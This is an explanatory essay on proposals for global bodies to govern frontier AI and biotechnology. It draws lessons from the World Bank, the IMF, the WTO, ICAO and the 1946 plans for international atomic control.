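# Global institutions for frontier technology: proposals for a World Bank for biotech or a UN for AI

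## What the proposals ask for and why

An international organisation is a standing body that states create by agreement, with its own staff, budget and decision rules. Since 1944 governments have founded such bodies to lend money, settle trade disputes, set rules for air travel and inspect nuclear plants. Since about 2018 researchers, company executives and officials have argued that governments should found similar bodies for frontier artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and biotechnology is the engineering of living things. Both fields are dual-use, meaning that the same tool can help to find a medicine or make a poison.

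### The two phrases

"A World Bank for biotech" suggests a public fund for laboratories, vaccine plants and research in places that private investors neglect, since the World Bank lends to poorer countries for development. "A UN for AI" suggests a worldwide forum that would write rules for AI and hear disputes about them, since nearly every state belongs to the United Nations (UN).

Nobody appears to have published a charter, a budget or a list of shareholders for a World Bank for biotech. The nearest proposals are narrower or vaguer. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, proposed a Research Ventures Fund inside the World Bank to pay for long-term research with a real chance of failure. It wanted donors to begin securing the money in 2019 and suggested starting with existing research consortia such as CGIAR, which works on crops and farming. The Tony Blair Institute proposed a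 goal more than an institution. Looking back on the rapid development of mRNA vaccines, it asked political leaders to develop "global biotech infrastructure".

The idea of a single institution for both technologies can be traced more clearly to *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar, a writer on technology. The book treats AI and synthetic biology as parts of one wave of technology that states must learn to contain. It proposes "some new kind of global institution devoted to technology", but its first step is modest, an authority that would audit AI and leave regulating and building to others. Metzl's *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance* proposes a new body with a much wider remit, under UN auspices, to deal with pandemics, climate change, nuclear weapons, AI and engineered biology together, and to grade every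 country each year on its preparedness.

Most of the detailed designs concern AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that people had discussed AI constantly for two years but had given far less attention to a parallel revolution in biotechnology.

### Why national rules may fall short

The first argument for international action is that harm can cross borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) note in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that AI systems which speed up drug discovery can also invent dangerous chemicals or reinvent known ones. Suppose a firm in one country puts such a system online, a user in a second country runs it, and the poison turns up in a third. The third country's rules, however good, bind neither the firm nor the user. Ho and colleagues conclude that a country's regulation may fail to manage the risks even within its own borders.

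They also cite estimates that the cost of the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a model that takes $100 million of computing power to train today would take $1 million four years from now. Many more actors, in many more jurisdictions, could then afford a capability that only a few rich companies can afford at first.

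A more drastic version of the argument appears in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI. The speaker argues that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would threaten everyone no matter where it was built, so a treaty must cover the whole globe. Unlike the worry about chemicals, that conclusion depends on a contested premise about how dangerous such a system would be.

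In biotechnology, people can also cross borders to escape a rule. For example, a clinic that may not edit embryos in one country can look for another where the rules are weak or absent. Germ-line editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that later generations inherit. In a passage quoted in Biopolitical Times' *AI, Biotech, and the Race to Control the Future*, Suleyman and Bhaskar cite a 2020 study of 106 countries by Françoise Baylis and three colleagues, which found patchy regulation of the practice. The *Biopolitical Times* reviewer accepts the need for global rules but complains that the book dismisses the difficulty of getting them. The reviewer also doubts that embryo editing is practical, since experiments had produced large deletions and rearrangements of DNA.

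Metzl finds the same unevenness in high-risk virology, where some jurisdictions have tough standards, some have weak ones and some have none. The spillover is physical as well as legal, because an infection that escapes from a badly run laboratory can spread to other countries. He wants each country to regulate well in line with its own values rather than follow one universal rulebook, but he wants no country to remain a regulatory "black hole".

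Governments are also cautious about acting first because laboratories and companies can move elsewhere. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) writes that states outside the European Union have hesitated to pass new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation away. Some governments may go further and offer looser rules to attract business. Suleyman and Bhaskar imagine a country desperate for investment that sees an opportunity in becoming an "anything-goes biohacker paradise". A common minimum standard would reduce the benefit of undercutting other countries' rules, if the countries most tempted to do so adopted it.

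Military and economic rivals face a further difficulty because neither can see whether the other is holding back. In an invented example, two states each score 10 if both restrain their AI programmes and 4 if both race. If only one races, it scores 8 and the other scores 0. If a state puts the chance of its rival's restraint at *p*, restraint scores 10*p* on average and racing scores 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above two-thirds. Both states would prefer mutual restraint, but both will race if each thinks the other is only 60 per cent likely to hold back.

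Verification means using inspections, measurements or records to check whether a state or company is doing what it agreed to do. It can raise *p*, but that is not always enough. If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8, each state does better by racing whatever it believes about the other, so an agreement needs penalties or rewards as well as inspectors. Much of the dispute over whether an agreement is possible is about which set of numbers is closer to the truth for frontier AI. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across the major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, but they think the great powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

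Most states can neither build frontier AI systems nor test the ones that reach their citizens. Chesterman reports that by 2022 companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. In 2021 the United States government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. About 750 million people lack stable electricity, and more than two billion have no internet connection. The UN's AI Advisory Body, for which Chesterman worked as principal researcher, found that the rich countries of the G7 all took part in every one of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred states took part in none. Chesterman adds that many people in developing countries worry less about AI being misused than about not being able to use it.

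### Three functions, and three others that people confuse with them

These problems call for different remedies. A government that worries about a neighbour's laxer rules wants common standards, while one that distrusts a rival wants inspectors and someone to judge their findings. A government without data centres or vaccine plants wants access to computing power or vaccines. Analogies with the World Bank and the UN obscure these differences, so it helps to consider separately each function a new body might perform.

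An *arbiter* rules on disputes between members, or decides whether a member has broken the rules. An arbiter for AI might have to decide whether a country had trained a model above an agreed size, when the accuser and the accused interpret the evidence differently. It could not rule on this until states had agreed on the limit.

A *lender of last resort* lends in a crisis when nobody else will. In a bank run, savers all want their money on the same day. The bank may own good loans, but it cannot turn them into cash that quickly, so the central bank lends it the cash. Tucker's *The lender of last resort and modern central banking* describes how central banks won praise for doing this on a vast scale after 2007, while critics accused them of straying into fiscal policy, the choices about public money that elected governments normally make.

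The idea of a lender of last resort can be extended to an institution that supplies vaccines, fuel or compute when normal supply fails. It would face a similar complaint, since somebody must decide who receives scarce doses first and who pays for unused ones. The World Bank mainly finances long-term development, so a close copy for biotechnology would help build vaccine plants between epidemics. To act during an epidemic, it would need further powers and either a stockpile or ready money.

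*Licensing coordination* means that states issue their own licences to common minimum standards and accept each other's. Tourists can rent cars abroad, for example, because the host country accepts the driving test they passed at home. Suleyman and Bhaskar want governments to let only certified developers produce the most sophisticated AI systems and DNA synthesisers, the machines that manufacture DNA to order. Coordination would make a developer's licence from one country valid in others, but it would also expose every participating country to the mistakes of the weakest licensing authority, unless someone checks those authorities.

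Scientific assessment establishes what experts know and leaves the decision to governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, proposes an international body to fill the gap in knowledge about AI. Inspection produces evidence about what a particular state or company has done, which an arbiter may then use. The same organisation can inspect and arbitrate, but finding undeclared equipment is a separate step from ruling that anyone broke a treaty.

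Joint research pools money and scientists to make something new, as European governments do at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Ho and colleagues suggest a joint project on AI safety. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* goes much further and favours an international project with a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. One reason is to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

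One organisation does not have to do all of this. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect a regime complex to govern AI, meaning several overlapping international bodies with none in charge of the others.

### Where an international organisation gets its powers

An international organisation has only the powers that states give it, usually by treaty. Negotiators agree on a text, governments sign it, and each state then ratifies it, in many countries after a vote in parliament. The treaty takes effect once a set number of states have ratified it, and a state that stays out has no duties under it. The founding text contains the organisation's mandate, the tasks and powers that its members have agreed to give it. Governments can act faster through an organisation that already exists. For example, the UN General Assembly can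 set up an expert panel by resolution, but it cannot use a resolution to require a country to license its AI companies.

Voting rules determine whose consent a decision needs. In the UN General Assembly, each member state has one vote. In the Security Council, which can order sanctions and authorise force, any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a substantive decision. The World Bank gives more votes to members with more shares. Choosing a voting rule would be among the hardest decisions for an AI organisation, because under equal voting states without a frontier developer could outvote the few that have one, while giving those few a veto would let them block any ruling against themselves.

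Members also exert control through funding. Lawfare points out that proposals for an international AI organisation often neglect funding, although some call for more than $100 billion in total. Members may owe fixed contributions under an agreed formula, or they may give voluntarily and attach conditions. Voluntary donors can steer an organisation's work without winning a vote, and they can leave it unable to plan if they stop giving. The World Health Organization depends heavily on voluntary money. Metzl observes that governments withheld the mandate and resources it needed even after the deadliest pandemic in a century.

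Enforcement depends on the members too. An organisation can publish a finding, suspend a member's votes or benefits, or refer the matter to the Security Council. It has no police, so trade sanctions work only if other states stop trading. Because companies build most frontier AI systems and treaties bind states, each government would also have to turn its promise into domestic law and apply that law to its own companies. Chesterman doubts that governments are well placed to do so. He writes that when they have used antitrust and intellectual property law against technology companies, their lawyers have been no match for the companies' lawyers.

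### The main objections

Critics of a new organisation make six main objections.

- The great powers will not join a body that could restrain their own programmes.
- Cheating will escape detection, a doubt that Mitcham and Fuchs raise in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI’s Wave* when they ask whether any nation or multilateral body could detect and prevent uncontained AI development.
- The organisation will be too slow, since AI already advances faster than governments can legislate or regulators can hire, as NUS's *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* warns in the course of arguing for stronger institutions.
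- Companies will capture it, a suspicion that Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* voices about an open letter, with AI company executives among its signatories, that "calls for institutions without saying who controls them".
- It will hold too much power, and nobody outside it will be able to correct its mistakes or remove its leaders.
- The analogies mislead, as the Stanford Social Innovation Review argues of the comparison with nuclear weapons, which in its view pushed governments towards stockpiling resources for national supremacy and made AI harder to regulate.

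## The postwar models for lending, settling disputes and recognising licences

Many designs for new institutions borrow from agreements that governments negotiated in 1944. Delegates at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, designed the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in July. Governments signed a convention on civil aviation in Chicago in December, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). A binding system for trade disputes followed in 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened. These bodies influence states because they control, or help their members control, things that states want, such as cheap credit, emergency cash or the right to sell in a foreign market.

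### How the World Bank turns promises into loans

The World Bank consists of two lenders. The original, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), lends to middle-income countries and to poorer countries it considers creditworthy. The International Development Association (IDA), created in 1960, gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries. Others imitate the IBRD's way of raising money because it produces a large fund from small contributions.

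Each member of the IBRD subscribes for shares but pays only part of the price. The rest is callable capital, money that members promise to pay only if the bank cannot meet its debts. The World Bank's founding *Articles of Agreement* made 80 per cent of each subscription callable and let the bank use the other 20 per cent for its operations.

In a hypothetical bank with the same proportions, member governments subscribe $50 billion, paying in $10 billion and leaving $40 billion callable. The bank's charter lets it lend up to its subscribed capital, so it can have $50 billion of loans outstanding, five times what members paid in. It lends the $10 billion it holds and raises the other $40 billion by selling bonds, which investors buy because the governments have promised an equal sum if the bank runs short.

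If the invented bank pays 4 per cent on its bonds and charges borrowers 4.5 per cent, it earns $2.25 billion a year in interest and pays out $1.6 billion. The remaining $650 million covers staff and losses and builds reserves. Suppose that, before the bank has any reserves, borrowers never repay $12 billion of their loans. The other $38 billion of loans is not enough to repay the $40 billion of bonds, so the bank calls $2 billion from its members in proportion to their shares. A member with a tenth of the shares owes $200 million.

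The lending limit in this example is close to the one the IBRD's founders chose. They capped loans and guarantees at the total of subscribed capital, reserves and surplus. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2024), the cap reassured investors before the bank had a financial record.

Today members pay in a much smaller share. By June 2025 they had subscribed $326.8 billion and paid in $22.9 billion, or about 7%, according to the World Bank's *Information Statement* (2025). The bank had $280 billion of loans outstanding, about $12 for every dollar paid in. This lending was supported by $40.4 billion of retained earnings as well as members' promises to pay the rest of their subscriptions. The bank's managers also watch a stricter limit than the founders' cap.

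Under that stricter limit, the bank's usable equity, which is mostly paid-in capital and reserves, must equal at least 18 per cent of its loans and similar commitments, so each dollar of usable equity can support at most $5.56 of lending. In March 2026 the ratio was 21.4 per cent, with $58.6 billion of equity against $273.2 billion of exposure, according to the World Bank's *Management's Discussion & Analysis and Condensed Quarterly Financial Statements* (2026). The World Bank's *Financial Results* put the ratio at 21.2 per cent and net loans at $293.3 billion at the end of September 2026. When the World Bank (2024) lowered the minimum ratio from 19 to 18 per cent, it expected to provide $30 billion more in financing.

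Ordinary callable capital does not count towards usable equity, although it makes up 93 per cent of the bank's total capital. GlobalCapital's *World Bank finds new ways to expand lending, creates enhanced callable capital* reports that an expert panel reviewing development banks for the G20 thought the banks were wasting a huge resource. Richardson, speaking for the World Bank, replied that members had pledged the money to repay bondholders if the bank could no longer function, not to increase lending. Humphrey (2024), in *The legal underpinnings of MDB callable capital*, supports part of that reply. He reads the treaties of the multilateral development banks (MDBs) as making callable capital a guarantee for bondholders, though one with substantial financial value.

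Much of that value comes through the bank's credit rating. In *IBRD (World Bank)* (2026), Moody's rates the bank's average borrower B1, well below investment grade. It rates the bank's own financial strength aa2, two steps below the top, and gives the bank the highest rating, Aaa, after taking into account strong support from shareholders. This rating lets the bank borrow cheaply and pass on the saving. Its borrowers also tend to pay it before their other creditors. Since 1947 they have fallen more than six months behind on payments 27 times, yet the bank has never written off a loan. It still seeks repayment from Zimbabwe, which has been in arrears since 2000.

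The bank has never called its capital, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank*, so no one knows how quickly members would pay, though their promises are legally binding. The World Bank's *IBRD Callable Capital* (2024) reports that some members said they could pay within days or weeks because their parliaments had already approved the money, while others would need a few months to a year. The bank's directors can, by a majority of votes, call capital before a default, which would give slower governments some time. The bank also examined what might lead to a call. In one scenario, its three largest borrowers all stopped paying at once, and the share of its portfolio in arrears reached nearly five times the highest level on record.

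A World Bank for biotech could copy this arrangement only where borrowers would repay. A government could borrow to build a vaccine plant and repay the loan from taxes or sales over 35 years, the IBRD's usual maximum. Research that may well fail and unused doses in a warehouse produce no such income. If the invented bank gave away $10 billion in grants, it would spend everything its members had paid in and have no loans to show bondholders. IDA, the closer precedent for that kind of spending, depends heavily on donors, who meet every three years to renegotiate their contributions and have committed $333 billion since 1960. The World Bank's later pandemic funds also rely on donors.

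### Emergency lending and the IMF

The IBRD exists mainly to finance development. It keeps a crisis buffer, which Moody's puts at $10 billion, but a country about to run out of foreign currency usually turns to the IMF. The standard test of a lender of last resort comes from *Lombard Street* (1873), in which Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, described how the Bank of England should behave in a panic. It should lend freely, at a high rate of interest, against collateral that would be good in normal times. Later economists usually add that the borrower must be solvent, owning more than it owes.

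A hypothetical bank shows why lending freely can save a sound business. The bank holds $100 million of good loans and $10 million in cash, and owes its savers $95 million, so its assets exceed its debts by $15 million. If savers suddenly ask for $60 million, the bank must raise another $50 million at once. At such short notice, buyers offer only 70 cents on the dollar for its loans, so it has to sell $71.4 million of them. The $21.4 million loss makes the bank insolvent.

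A central bank can prevent this by lending the $50 million at a high interest rate and holding the bank's loans as collateral. The high rate discourages banks that could borrow elsewhere and gives the borrower a reason to repay early. The collateral protects the central bank, and a bank whose loans were already bad would have little collateral to offer.

The IMF does something similar for governments but cannot follow the rule closely. A central bank can create its own currency, while the IMF lends from a pool that its members supply. Each member has a quota, broadly linked to the size of its economy, that determines how much it pays in and most of its votes, and guides how much it can borrow. Members pay up to a quarter of their quota in widely accepted currencies or reserve assets and the rest in their own currency. The IMF can also borrow from richer members.

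States also have little that a foreign lender could seize, so the IMF relies on conditionality, the policy changes that a borrower must accept to receive a loan. A government might agree to reduce its deficit, raise interest rates or let its currency fall, in the hope that the country will earn enough foreign currency to repay. The IMF pays most of these loans in instalments and can withhold the next one if the government has not kept its promises.

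Negotiating those promises can take weeks or months, whereas a central bank can lend the same afternoon. Since 2009 the IMF has let countries with strong economic records apply for a credit line before they need it, then draw on it without accepting new conditions. This is faster and closer to Bagehot's rule, although the countries in the worst trouble are unlikely to qualify.

Critics of both kinds of lender worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, if investors think a government has a 10 per cent chance of default, and that they would lose half their money if it defaulted, they will want about five percentage points of extra interest to cover the expected loss. If they believe the IMF will rescue them in four out of five defaults, they will need only one point. The government can then borrow more cheaply and may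 borrow more than it should.

Defenders of the IMF reply that few governments will risk a crisis to get a loan with painful conditions attached. That is a fair answer about governments, but the conditions do not fall on the investors who lent carelessly. A stronger reply is that refusing to lend may ruin bystanders, including countries that borrowed prudently but lost access to credit when investors panicked. However, this argument is most persuasive in large crises, when a lender may also have most reason to doubt that the borrower is solvent.

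In May 2010 Greece sought a loan so large that the IMF's rules required Greece's debt to be sustainable with high probability. The IMF's staff could not say that it was, so the board added an exception for crises that might spread to other countries, and lent the money. Private creditors who still held Greek bonds in 2012 took large losses, but by then others had sold theirs or been repaid in full. The IMF abolished the exception in 2016.

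A reserve of vaccines or computing power would carry a similar risk, because a government sure of a share in an emergency would have less reason to pay for its own supply. The reserve's managers could require members to contribute in advance, much as the IMF requires quotas, but this would be hardest for poor countries.

### Votes in proportion to money

The IMF, like the World Bank, ties votes to the money members contribute. In June 2025 the United States had 15.79 per cent of the votes in the IBRD, followed by Japan with 7.00 per cent and China with 5.85 per cent. In the IMF the American share is about 16.5 per cent. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so no single country controls everyday lending, but changes to the founding texts need 85 per cent of the votes. The other IBRD members together hold 84.21 per cent, so they cannot pass an amendment without the United States. Changes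 to IMF quotas need the same 85 per cent majority, which gives the United States a veto over the distribution of votes there.

This veto can cause long delays even when a government supports the change. In 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that doubled quotas and moved votes towards emerging economies. It took effect only in January 2016, the month after the US Congress approved it.

A newer example is the IBRD's old lending limit, which its governors voted to delete in July 2023. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office warned that without the change, new lending would eventually have to fall from a planned $36 billion a year to less than $20 billion. Three-fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the votes, must accept the deletion. In 2024 the US Congress had before it a request for permission to accept it (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In February 2026 Moody's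 reported that members were still ratifying it.

The case against unequal voting is that the countries affected by a decision often have little say in it. Borrowers accept the IMF's conditions, but countries that do not expect to borrow hold most of the votes. Large shareholders can also prevail without a formal veto, as they did in June 2026, when the World Bank's board abandoned a goal of devoting 45 per cent of its investments to climate projects. The World Resources Institute's *World Bank Extends Climate Change Action Plan* (2026) attributes the decision to a demand by the United States and a few other countries, including Russia and Saudi Arabia, which nearly 100 members resisted.

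The World Bank's climate finance goal was part of a plan that was about to expire. Keeping it required a new decision, which opponents could block by withholding their agreement. Carbon Brief's *How will the World Bank's abandoned finance goal affect climate action* reports that the United States had pressured the bank and its shareholders for months. The bank had been meeting the goal, with climate projects making up 48 per cent of its financing in 2025, so poor performance was not why members dropped it.

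Supporters of weighted voting answer that countries will not contribute large sums, or guarantee large debts, if others can spend the money over their objections. The IBRD's credit rating depends on those guarantees, and a high rating lowers the interest rates its borrowers pay. This is a good reason to give contributors more votes, but it does not by itself justify giving one of them a veto. Lowering the threshold for amendments to 80 per cent would leave the United States with the largest vote but end its power to block amendments alone. That change would require amending the Articles, which takes 85 per cent of the vote, so the United States could block it. The founders of a new bank could choose a threshold more freely because no member would yet have a veto.

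### Panels and appeals at the WTO

A WTO case begins when one government complains that another has broken a trade agreement. The two must first hold talks. If they have not settled after 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel, normally of three people, who hear both sides and write a report. Under the rules, either side may then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and assigns three members to each case. Panel rulings can touch on sensitive national regulations, as in the 2006 case over Europe's delays in approving genetically modified crops.

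WTO members adopt the final report on a dispute unless they all agree to reject it. Rejection is almost impossible because the winning government would have to agree to it. Before 1995 the losing government could block a report by withholding its consent, and the WTO's founders wanted to end that practice.

A government that loses a WTO dispute must change its policy within a reasonable period. If it does not, the complainant can ask for permission to retaliate. Suppose an illegal tariff costs one country's exporters $200 million a year. Their government might get permission to raise its own tariffs on the offender's goods until the offender's exporters lose about the same amount. The WTO itself does not collect fines or impose sanctions.

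This remedy suits large economies better than small ones. Antigua and Barbuda gained little power to change American policy by winning a WTO case against US restrictions on online gambling. The United States kept the restrictions, and in 2007 WTO arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Antigua feared that higher tariffs on American goods would mostly hurt its own consumers, so it asked to suspend protection of American intellectual property instead.

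The WTO's founders removed the loser's veto over rulings, but appointing Appellate Body members requires consensus, so any WTO member can block an appointment. The United States blocked the reappointment of one Appellate Body member in 2016 and every appointment from 2017. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, leaving only one, too few to hear a new appeal.

American officials complained that the Appellate Body had created obligations that governments had never agreed to, treated its own rulings as binding precedents and missed its 90-day deadline. Some other members partly agreed, and in 2019 they discussed new rules to restrain the Appellate Body, but the United States considered the rules inadequate. A court that exceeded its mandate would need correcting, but blocking appointments does not correct it, because this stops sound rulings along with bad ones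 and lets one member act for all.

Panels can still issue reports, but a losing government can now appeal to a body that has no one to hear the case. The other members cannot adopt the report while the appeal is pending, so losing governments have regained much of the blocking power they gave up in 1995. Indonesia appealed in this way in December 2022 after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore. In 2020 the European Union, China and some other members agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but this arrangement applies only to governments that have joined it, and the United States has not joined.

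An arbiter for AI could fail in the same way if its founders protected its judgments from a veto but required unanimous consent to replace its judges. They could avoid this by letting a large majority appoint judges, or by keeping judges in office until their successors take over. Either rule might lead a great power to refuse to join, so making the court more secure could reduce its membership.

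### Disputes under the Chicago Convention

In civil aviation, the ICAO Council decides disputes about the meaning or application of the Chicago Convention that the states concerned cannot settle by negotiation, under Article 84. The Council is ICAO's governing body, made up of representatives of 36 states, so no arbitrators have to be appointed for it to hear a case. A party to a dispute may not vote on it. The loser can appeal to a special tribunal or to the International Court of Justice, which replaced the court named in the treaty.

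No single state can stop the Council from sitting, because each state also needs it for other business. But the parties must accept judges who are mainly diplomats and who represent governments with their own interests.

States seldom use ICAO's procedure for settling disputes. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, in the aviation chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), explain that agreements between two countries usually offer a quicker route, such as consultation or arbitration. They add that a government sometimes brings a dispute to ICAO mainly to put pressure on the other side, and that most disputes end before the Council decides them.

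In May 2025 the ICAO Council decided the merits of a dispute for the first time, upholding claims by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia had broken international air law in the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russia rejected the decision. ICAO cannot seize aircraft or collect compensation. Its Assembly can suspend a defaulting state's vote, and other states can refuse access to their airspace, but many had already closed theirs to Russian aircraft after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

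### How aviation licences cross borders

ICAO has been better at setting safety standards than at judging disputes. An airline that flies abroad needs foreign authorities to trust its aircraft and pilots, but no country could easily test every foreign crew that arrived. The Chicago Convention avoids the need for such tests by combining common minimum standards with national licences.

The process begins when the Council refers a safety problem to the Air Navigation Commission, a group of 19 experts whom states nominate and the Council appoints. One of the commission's technical panels studies the problem and may draft a rule. The commission revises the draft and sends it to the Council, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority. Member states then have three months to object. Unless most of them do, the rule takes effect four months after adoption. The rules cover matters such as pilot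 licences, flight recorders, collision warnings and the transport of lithium batteries.

ICAO expects states to comply with its standards but only to try to follow its recommended practices. A state that does not intend to meet a standard can notify ICAO of how its own rules will differ. This prevents one reluctant government from blocking the others, but a global standard may not apply everywhere. Heffernan and Schwartz argue that states have a practical reason to comply eventually, because other countries may otherwise withhold approval from their airlines.

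Each state then writes the standards into its own law and issues certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly and its crew are competent. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, other members must recognise those certificates if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A passenger flying from Nairobi to Paris on a Kenyan aircraft therefore relies on certificates issued by Kenya, not by France or ICAO.

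Some countries go further through their own agreements. The United States and the European Union accept many of each other's safety findings because they consider their rules compatible enough. This saves regulators from repeating each other's work, but it depends on a detailed trust between the two authorities that 193 states could not all have in one another.

ICAO audits member states to check whether their laws and regulations meet its standards. It publishes the results, points out serious safety concerns and helps governments correct them. National regulators remain responsible for individual airlines and airports, which ICAO does not inspect. It also cannot fine a state that fails an audit or ground that state's aircraft.

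Other states impose the penalty, especially those with large markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators itself, and rates a country Category 1 if it meets ICAO standards and Category 2 if it does not. The European Union keeps a list of airlines it considers seriously unsafe and bars them from its airspace and airports.

In May 2021, for example, the FAA found that Mexico did not meet ICAO standards and moved it to Category 2. ICAO itself imposed no sanction, but the downgrade stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States, the world's largest air market. They could continue their existing flights, but American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight codes. The FAA also gave Mexico technical help, and it restored Category 1 status in September 2023.

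This form of enforcement works best against a country that would lose more from being shut out of a market than the market would lose by excluding it. It offers less protection when the most trusted regulator makes the mistake. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and other authorities largely relied on its work, before two crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and ICAO could not have grounded it for either country. European regulators carried out their own review before they let it fly again. Mutual recognition spread the FAA's error abroad, but each country's right to refuse an aircraft limited the damage.

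Governments and airlines also broadly agree on what a safe flight is, and a crash is usually hard to hide. Designers of AI licences cannot assume they will have either advantage. ICAO has made slower progress where its members want different things. On security, the United States sets its own screening rules and may turn away foreign airlines that do not follow them. On carbon emissions, the European Union lost patience and applied its own trading scheme to foreign airlines, which pushed ICAO towards a compromise, a carbon-offsetting scheme of its own. China and Russia declined to join the voluntary first phase, arguing that the targets were unfair to developing countries. They have said they will take part in the mandatory second phase, which begins in 2027.

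## Atomic energy: the world authority rejected in 1946 and the agency created in 1957

Governments that wanted to control atomic energy after 1945 had to plan for the possibility that a country would secretly build weapons that could destroy cities. In 1946 the United States proposed a world authority that would own and run every dangerous nuclear activity, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957, leaves nuclear plants in national or private hands and sends inspectors to check them.

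### Why inspection looked hopeless

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee recruited five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. About seven weeks later they delivered the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

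Most early proposals relied on nations promising not to build atomic bombs and on inspectors checking that they complied. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, started with the same idea but unanimously rejected it. Nuclear power and atomic bombs both require uranium and many of the same plants. Inspectors at a lawful plant would therefore have to account for everything it produced, or guess what its owner meant to do with the product.

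The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium used in bombs, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to watch the staff as well as the meters, and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that talented engineers would take such a dreary job. They expected citizens, Americans as much as anyone, to resent foreigners prying into mines and factories. Each visit would also imply official doubt about the host country's honesty.

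An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science, and its staff would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. National rivalry was the underlying problem. If every country could own plants that it might quickly convert to making bombs, each would fear that a neighbour was about to do so, and that fear would be a reason to start a secret programme. The consultants still thought inspection vital, so they looked for a way to make the inspectors' job small enough to do.

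### An authority that would own the dangerous parts

The 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations relied on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, the other useful metal, needs uranium to start one. The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of both metals, run the mines and refineries, and build and operate the reactors and separation plants that could make bomb material. It would also do its own research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if scientists found another way to make a bomb.

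Nations, universities and companies could do the rest under licence, including running research reactors, making radioactive materials for medicine and eventually generating power. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which it would first treat so that nobody could use it directly in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that such denaturing is not technically possible, though people believed at the time that it was.

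The Authority's monopoly would make violations easier to prove. If governments simply promised not to build bombs, a national separation plant would be legal, and inspectors would have to show that someone was secretly diverting part of its output. Under the monopoly, no government could own such a plant, so finding one would be enough to prove a violation. Other countries would get a clear warning without having to agree on anyone's motives.

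The Authority could also choose plant designs that were easy to audit, and leave a uranium deposit in the ground if its output would be hard to track. Many of its inspectors would be working scientists who visited laboratories as colleagues and noticed what was happening there. Barnard and colleagues thought this would attract better people than a police force could.

A government might still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that no country would gain a decisive lead if the agreement collapsed. That could mean building a reactor away from the cities that most needed its power. The consultants left open how to compensate the owners of uranium deposits, which mines to work first and how an international body would sell electricity inside a national economy.

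The consultants accepted that a country might hide one mine or one laboratory, but thought that nobody could conceal the whole effort from mine to bomb. The Soviet Union came close to concealing all of it. Its first test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. This is only partial evidence against the consultants' view, because the Authority's geologists would have had a right of entry that American intelligence officers lacked.

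### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch presented it to the 12-country UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In the speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the proposed Authority and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences including possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence.

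Baruch argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A great power that broke the rules could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, so he wanted the treaty to remove the veto in such cases. The consultants had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode. Baruch's plan also left more of the mining and refining to private companies than theirs did.

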